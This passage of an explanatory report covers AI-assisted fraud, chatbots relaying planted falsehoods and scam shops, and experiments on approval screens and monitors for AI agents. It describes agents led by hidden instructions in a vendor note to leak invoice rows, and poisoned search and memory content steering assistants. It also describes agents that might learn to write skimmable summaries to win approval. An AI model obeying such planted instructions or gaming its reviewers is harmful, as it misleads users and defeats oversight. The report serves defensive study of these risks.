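AI appears in 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. The average loss in the complaints involving AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Investment scams, an expensive type of fraud, account for $632 million of the $893 million lost, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses.

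Phishing emails seem to account for a small part of the losses involving AI. *SoK* cites reported losses of just over $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. Business email compromise, with or without AI, cost victims $3 billion, according to ASIS International.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum, and the FBI itself says the figure could be too low. Victims can report a cloned voice or an obviously fake video, but someone who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or AI wrote it. As AI gets better at imitating ordinary correspondents, it will appear in the statistics less often.

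The figure may not be a floor, however, because it covers the full loss in every complaint that referenced AI, including losses that would have occurred anyway. If a fraudster used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a scam that would have worked without it, AI added nothing to the victim's loss. To isolate AI's share, investigators would need to know which tools the criminal used and how the same scam would have gone without them, and they can't learn either from a complaint form.

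Total losses rose 26%, or roughly $4.3 billion, in 2025. Even if all losses in the AI category were additional, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise. The rest could include losses from AI use that nobody recognised, but it could also come from more victims reporting crimes, larger investments in cryptocurrency, or criminals stealing more without AI.

### False news that chatbots repeat

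AI can write false news as cheaply as phishing messages, and chatbots can also repeat false stories they find online. In an August 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Many chatbots had gained access to web search during that year, which let them answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to false reports about those events.

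The 35% includes both chatbots that help produce deception, by writing a false article on request, and chatbots that relay it, by misinforming a neutral user. NewsGuard asks about each false claim in three ways, as a neutral user, as someone who already believes it, and as someone who wants help spreading it. Only the neutral questions apply directly to a person who just wants to know what happened. NewsGuard also chooses claims that are already circulating, so its result is not the error rate for news questions in general. The chatbots have also changed considerably since then.

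Estimates of how often chatbots repeat false claims from Pravda, a Russian network of websites, are disputed and depend heavily on the questions asked. The network publishes millions of articles but has few human readers, so researchers suspect its purpose is to get AI systems to absorb its claims, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33% of the time.

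Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. They concluded that the references mostly reflected data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim, it may find only pages that promote the claim.

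These findings conflict less than they appear to, because NewsGuard asked about falsehoods that the network is pushing, while Alyukov and colleagues used a different and less concentrated set of questions. Neither study measured how often real users ask such questions. The disagreement is mainly about cause. If the network works by filling gaps in reliable coverage, its millions of articles on well-covered events achieve little, and reliable publishers could weaken it by writing about the obscure claims.

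A chatbot's citations may not help people much in checking its news answers. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from real news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and that error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The test didn't measure whether the tools accept false stories as true, but readers who can't find the source of a true story will find it harder to recognise a story that has no source.

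### More persuasive and less accurate

Repeating a false claim does not necessarily make anyone believe it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured changes in opinion across 707 issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

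Additional training for persuasion raised the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% increase would raise an effect of 10 points to about 15. Using a larger model or adapting the argument to the individual made less difference. The successful methods worked largely by getting the models to present more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

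The number of claims, rather than the false ones among them, may have persuaded readers. A model told to supply as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones and start making mistakes. In that case, someone could end up with a persuasive model that makes false claims without wanting it to lie. For example, a company that trains a sales assistant only on whether customers buy might get more false statements as a side effect.

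Personal details can reduce suspicion, as they did in the phishing studies, without making an argument much more persuasive. A colleague's name in a phishing email makes the sender seem genuine. In a debate about taxes, everyone already knows they are talking to an AI system, and knowing the reader's age doesn't make the system's argument any better.

Participants in these experiments had also agreed to talk with the models, whereas a propagandist would first have to persuade people to start a conversation.

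### The shopping audit

The latest large test of chatbots' advice on where to buy things dates from September 2026, when Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The Verge reported the results in November. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises them, and a Russian-language article, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), describes the method in more detail.

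The questions asked where to buy a brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. Podqi collected 6,795 answers and counted those that contained a risky site:

| Chatbot | Answers with a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

About 9% of answers contained a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Roughly one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky site.

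ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, alerting users in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, the other two could have warned users in only about 3% of theirs. Perplexity called one site unrelated to the clothing brand Stüssy the brand's official shop and guaranteed that the products sold there were authentic.

"Risky" is a broad category that includes shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address is not an active scam, but a fraudster could buy it later, and the chatbot's old recommendation would then lead to a working one.

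The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing, both in September. That drop is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, so their ranking may not last. Podqi wrote the questions itself, has no data on whether anyone clicked or lost money, and sells protection against the problem it measured.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate for a narrower danger. Netcraft, which also sells security services, asked four assistants about the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. The rate may be lower partly because large banks have well-known websites. In the Podqi audit, risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. They appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional websites, where some of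 the brands had no regional shop and so no correct address to find.

AI tools can also give bad advice when no scammer is involved. The consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions and found inaccurate and risky advice on subjects such as money and health. One question, described in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, put Britain's annual allowance for tax-free savings accounts at £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT did not correct the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules.

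### When a false page has no competition

The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. Its website disappeared, but people kept looking for the bags. Scammers put up copies of the site, and ChatGPT recommended them to people who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, according to findings from the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported by Futurism. The fake shops take orders, deliver nothing and steal buyers' payment details, according to TechSpot.

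The scammers filled a data void with a fake shopping site. They needed no hidden instructions, because people were asking about a shop that no longer had its own website. This fits Zscaler's finding that no model accepted a fake website when the genuine one was also available for comparison.

A BBC journalist demonstrated the same weakness with a harmless lie. He published a web article ranking technology journalists at eating hot dogs and, as Landymore recounts, tricked ChatGPT into telling other users that he was a renowned champion. Presumably nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating, so nothing contradicted the claim. The test shows that one person can plant a false fact about an obscure subject, but not that he could have done the same for the result of an election.

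Other tests suggest that a planted claim can sometimes succeed even when it competes with other content. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes research in which one short comment on a discussion site influenced AI search results. The researchers tried blocking sites with user comments, screening sources and checking the final answer, but none of these worked well without making the answers worse. A filter for unnatural text backfired because the planted text was more fluent than real people's comments. A language model can write this kind of fluent text, and another model can then relay the deception to users.

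In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, reported by ConsumerAffairs, six of nine models recommended an invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. The company appeared in simulated search results, so the test measured whether models adopt a false claim once they have read it. It did not measure how often they would find the claim in a real search.

Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different shops, so a single false page is likely to reach only some of the people who ask.

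### Does the supply of falsehoods matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains far more false stories than anyone could read. Most people see few of them, and a small group that looks for them does most of the reading. They conclude that demand and distribution limit the reach of misinformation, so making it easier to produce changes little.

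This argument is strong for AI-written news. Someone who generates 10,000 false articles still has to find readers, and the Pravda network's small human audience shows how hard that can be. The argument applies less well to phishing, because the sender doesn't depend on people looking for the emails. Distribution still matters, as the disruption of Tycoon2FA showed, but easier tailoring can make each delivered message more effective.

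The argument applies least well to relayed deception. The people who asked about Russell & Bromley wanted a real handbag and the assistant gave them a fake shop, so the scam did not depend on demand for falsehoods. The assistant also distributed the scam without the scammer having to build a following or send emails. More than half of the 4,189 British adults in a Which? survey in September 2025 said they use AI to search the web, so the potential audience is large.

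But relayed deception has its own limits, which a simple formula makes clearer. If *Q* people ask a question, the assistant recommends the false page with probability *s*, and a person who gets the recommendation acts on it with probability *b*, then

expected victims = *Q* × *s* × *b*

Publishing more pages may raise *s*, but the scammer has little control over *Q*. The two also tend to work against each other, because questions that many people ask usually have many good answers. Here are two invented cases in which 5% of people act on the recommendation:

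| | People who ask | Chance of a bad recommendation | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular brand with an official shop | 50,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Closed retailer with no website | 5,000 | 20% | 50 |

The closed retailer produces 20 times as many victims from a tenth as many questions. A scammer would do best with subjects that people still ask about but that reliable sources have stopped covering or have not yet covered, such as small brands, new products and breaking news. The damage therefore still depends on demand, though on demand for answers about poorly covered subjects rather than for misinformation.

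Scammers have manipulated search engines for years, and a person who finds a fake shop through Google loses the same money as one who finds it through an assistant. The added harm depends on how many more people an assistant misleads than a page of search results would have. Nobody has yet published a comparison of purchases by people shown the same fake shops through an assistant and through a search engine.

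Assistants that can pay as well as recommend also change *b*. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test of nine models over 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs. Claude Opus never did, so if each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time. A shopper using a chatbot would have seen the fake shop before paying, but one using an agent that buys on its own could lose the money just by choosing the wrong model.

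## Tests of warnings and approval screens

A fair test of an approval screen counts the good recommendations people reject, the bad ones they accept, and the time they spend. A screen that only let people refuse would stop every fraud, but it would also stop all of the firm's work. HAT-Lab's three warnings were not tested this way, because every task contained a problem.

The best-supported change is to show people the facts they need to judge a request. Making them think before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results, and stating the AI's uncertainty has helped less.

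### Showing the consequence of a whole workflow

Most approval requests show only the agent's next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

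In November 2026, the team reported a test of four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

The simplest screen briefly described the next action. Another added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller one also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in order. The consequence screen had the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but the volunteer still had to judge whether that broke the user's rule.

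| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the consequence screen as with the short description. Most of that 30.8-point drop came from having more facts, as the log alone accounts for 22.5 points.

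The evidence that organising the facts helped is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The clearest benefit was that volunteers made each decision about five seconds faster. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

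However, the consequence screen doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, and people refused 14.2% of harmless requests instead of 8.3%. Its benefits outweigh these drawbacks when half of the requests are unsafe, as they were in the study. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved the same way, the screen would stop about 31 more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding. A firm could limit these drawbacks by using the screen only for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. People might also pay less attention to the screen if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

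The experiment assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In a real product, software would have to determine what they should say. The team built a monitor that keeps its own record of which file came from which, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. It did worse when parts of the record were missing.

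A wrong statement could mislead people just as a wrong recommendation does. The screen therefore lets users open the evidence behind each claim, but Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would catch an error. The team also cites an earlier interface that helped people find errors in agents' logs faster but gave them more false confidence.

Such a screen might show the bookkeeper that the account number came from an invoice that arrived on Monday. It would be much more useful if it also showed that the firm had always paid this supplier into a different account. To show this, the monitor would need access to the firm's payment history as well as a record of the current task.

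### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they accept a system's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. In the commit-first design, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

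Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. This is how often people identified it correctly:

| Condition | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

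The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost to wrong advice. Accuracy across all questions did not change significantly, which suggests that participants also relied less on good advice. Based on the rounded averages, accuracy appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Participants found the forcing designs more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues reported results for the three designs together and found no significant differences among them. The results therefore support forcing designs as a group but don't show how well the commit-first design works by itself.

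Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In another test it describes, withholding part of the AI's solution to make people think reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better.

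Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared ways of questioning people about an AI system's plan for a writing task. The 214 participants saw the plan and a draft. Some then had to identify the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some answered both kinds of question, and some answered neither. Three of the five plans contained an error.

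According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". They did significantly better than the what-if questions, but no kind of question did significantly better than asking none. The questions didn't significantly increase people's overall workload or make them reject more good drafts.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show that the questions about assumptions made people less accurate. However, it contradicts the raw results in two ways: it reverses the order of all four groups, and it shows people as more accurate on the flawed plans rather than less. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. Until the team explains the discrepancy, this result is weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

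A commit-first design is hard to apply to the supplier payment because the bookkeeper won't have memorized the account number. The firm could hide the assistant's number until she had entered the one from the firm's payment records. That would catch the forgery, but mostly because the records hold the correct number, and software could compare the two numbers without her typing anything.

### Sources and uncertainty

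In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones when the AI's answers included source links. But the links led to real pages that the AI's error had not affected.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to a 40-page contract may therefore help much less than a link to the relevant line in it.

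The evidence for stating uncertainty is weaker. In one version of the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording the AI's uncertainty honestly didn't make readers' own answers more accurate. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertainty lowered people's trust.

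Neither kind of display would help the bookkeeper unless it drew on something the forger didn't write, such as last year's payment.

### Asking the assistant or calling the supplier

Suppose the bookkeeper has four payments of $500 to suppliers with new bank details, and two of the changes are forgeries. To check one of the changes, she can ask her AI assistant to explain why the new account number is right, or call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had on file.

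A "yes" is useful only if she would be less likely to hear it about a forgery than about a genuine change:

odds of forgery after a "yes" = odds before × P("yes" if forged) / P("yes" if genuine)

In this invented example, the assistant has read only the invoice. It answers "yes" 95% of the time whether the change is forged or genuine, so its answer leaves the chance of forgery at 50%. It may correctly add that the amount matches the purchase order, which makes the payment seem safer, but the forger copied the expected amount.

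The supplier knows its own account number. If it confirms 98% of genuine changes and 2% of forged ones, a "yes" lowers the chance of forgery from 50% to 2%. Each call costs $10 in staff time, so checking all four payments costs $40 and will probably save the $1,000 in the two forged ones. The firm may also pay a supplier late if nobody answers the phone.

The bookkeeper has to get the phone number from somewhere other than the new invoice, since a forger can fake a phone number as easily as an account number. Old contact records are safer, provided the assistant hasn't updated them from the same invoice.

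Questioning the assistant can still expose other problems, such as that it swapped two digits or took the number from a stored memory. She could also ask it to compare the number with last year's payments, although telling agents to verify has helped only modestly in tests.

### The advice from OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP advises companies to automate low-risk approvals, limit the number of requests, and send the riskiest ones to human reviewers first. This advice fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but it depends on how well the company can score risk. A forger will try to make a fraudulent invoice look routine, so a risk score based on that invoice may well be low.

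OWASP also recommends giving reviewers AI-written summaries that explain decisions, to help them decide faster and with better information. It gives no measurements to support this, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues warned about polished explanations when they announced OWASP's Top 10. The advice and the warning could both be right, because a summary based on an independent record is very different from one written by the agent that made the recommendation. OWASP's advice would be safer if it specified summaries based on an independent record.

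Microsoft tells users to check what their assistant has stored and delete anything suspicious. This is good advice against memory poisoning because people can see the planted content directly, although they still have to recognise it. Hovering over an AI link before clicking can also show that it contains more than a request for a summary.

Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The answer might mention the stored entry, but an assistant that has accepted a false claim may repeat it and cite the page where it was planted. The advice also applies only to users who are already suspicious, and most participants in HAT-Lab never became suspicious.

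### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of, especially when the system makes recommendations for decisions that people will take.

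Awareness is a modest goal, because the physicians in Qazi's trial were still susceptible to wrong recommendations after taking the course. The duty to let people interpret and override the output could do more if companies meet it by giving overseers facts they can check.

The article covers only high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, so the article matters to recruiters who receive résumés with hidden text. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that prepares supplier payments.

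The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### Can people be the last defence?

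In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. They build on an old observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They add that companies may use people's approvals to train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

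One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting decline includes self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it only indirectly supports the claim about people who approve agents' actions.

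The paper proposes many remedies and tests none of them. Three would be fairly easy for a firm to try:

| Proposal | How it might work for payments | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Insert a fake wrong account number and see whether the reviewer catches it | Anthropic's planted command measured attention, but did not test whether such exercises improve it |
| Rotate reviewers | Move staff between approving payments and preparing them by hand | The paper cites a 1996 study of automated systems, but offers no test with AI agents |
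| Separate roles | Have someone who doesn't benefit from the payment approve it | An argument about incentives, with no test in the paper |

Planting errors seems the most useful measure to try first, because the firm would at least learn how often its reviewers miss a wrong number. The firm would have to keep the fake payments from reaching the bank. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff. Separating roles could stop an employee from rushing a payment through, but the second person would still miss the forgery if they had only the same invoice to check.

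Relying on people is hardest to justify where software can enforce a clear rule. Hossain and colleagues let their monitor automatically block any action it flagged or couldn't assess. In 120 attacks on each of two small agents, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. With the monitor on, about a tenth of the harmful actions the agents proposed went through, while volunteers with the consequence screen approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

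The usual reply is that only people know what they intended, and the same research also supports this. Without the user's instructions to compare against, the monitor caught 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, compared with 69 when it had them. Its false alarms rose from five to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

But people can provide that knowledge before the agent starts, by setting rules when they aren't in a hurry. Software can then enforce the rules and leave people to decide only the cases it can't resolve. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which the screen shows the person exactly what evidence is missing. The problem remains if people can easily waive the rules. In Yan's simulated office, participants with standing rules personally approved most of the overreaching actions that went through.

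The forged invoice is hard for both the software and the bookkeeper to catch. Software can block payments to new accounts, but that would also stop payments to suppliers who really have changed banks. The bookkeeper knows she meant to pay her packaging supplier, but she has to ask the supplier which account is theirs.
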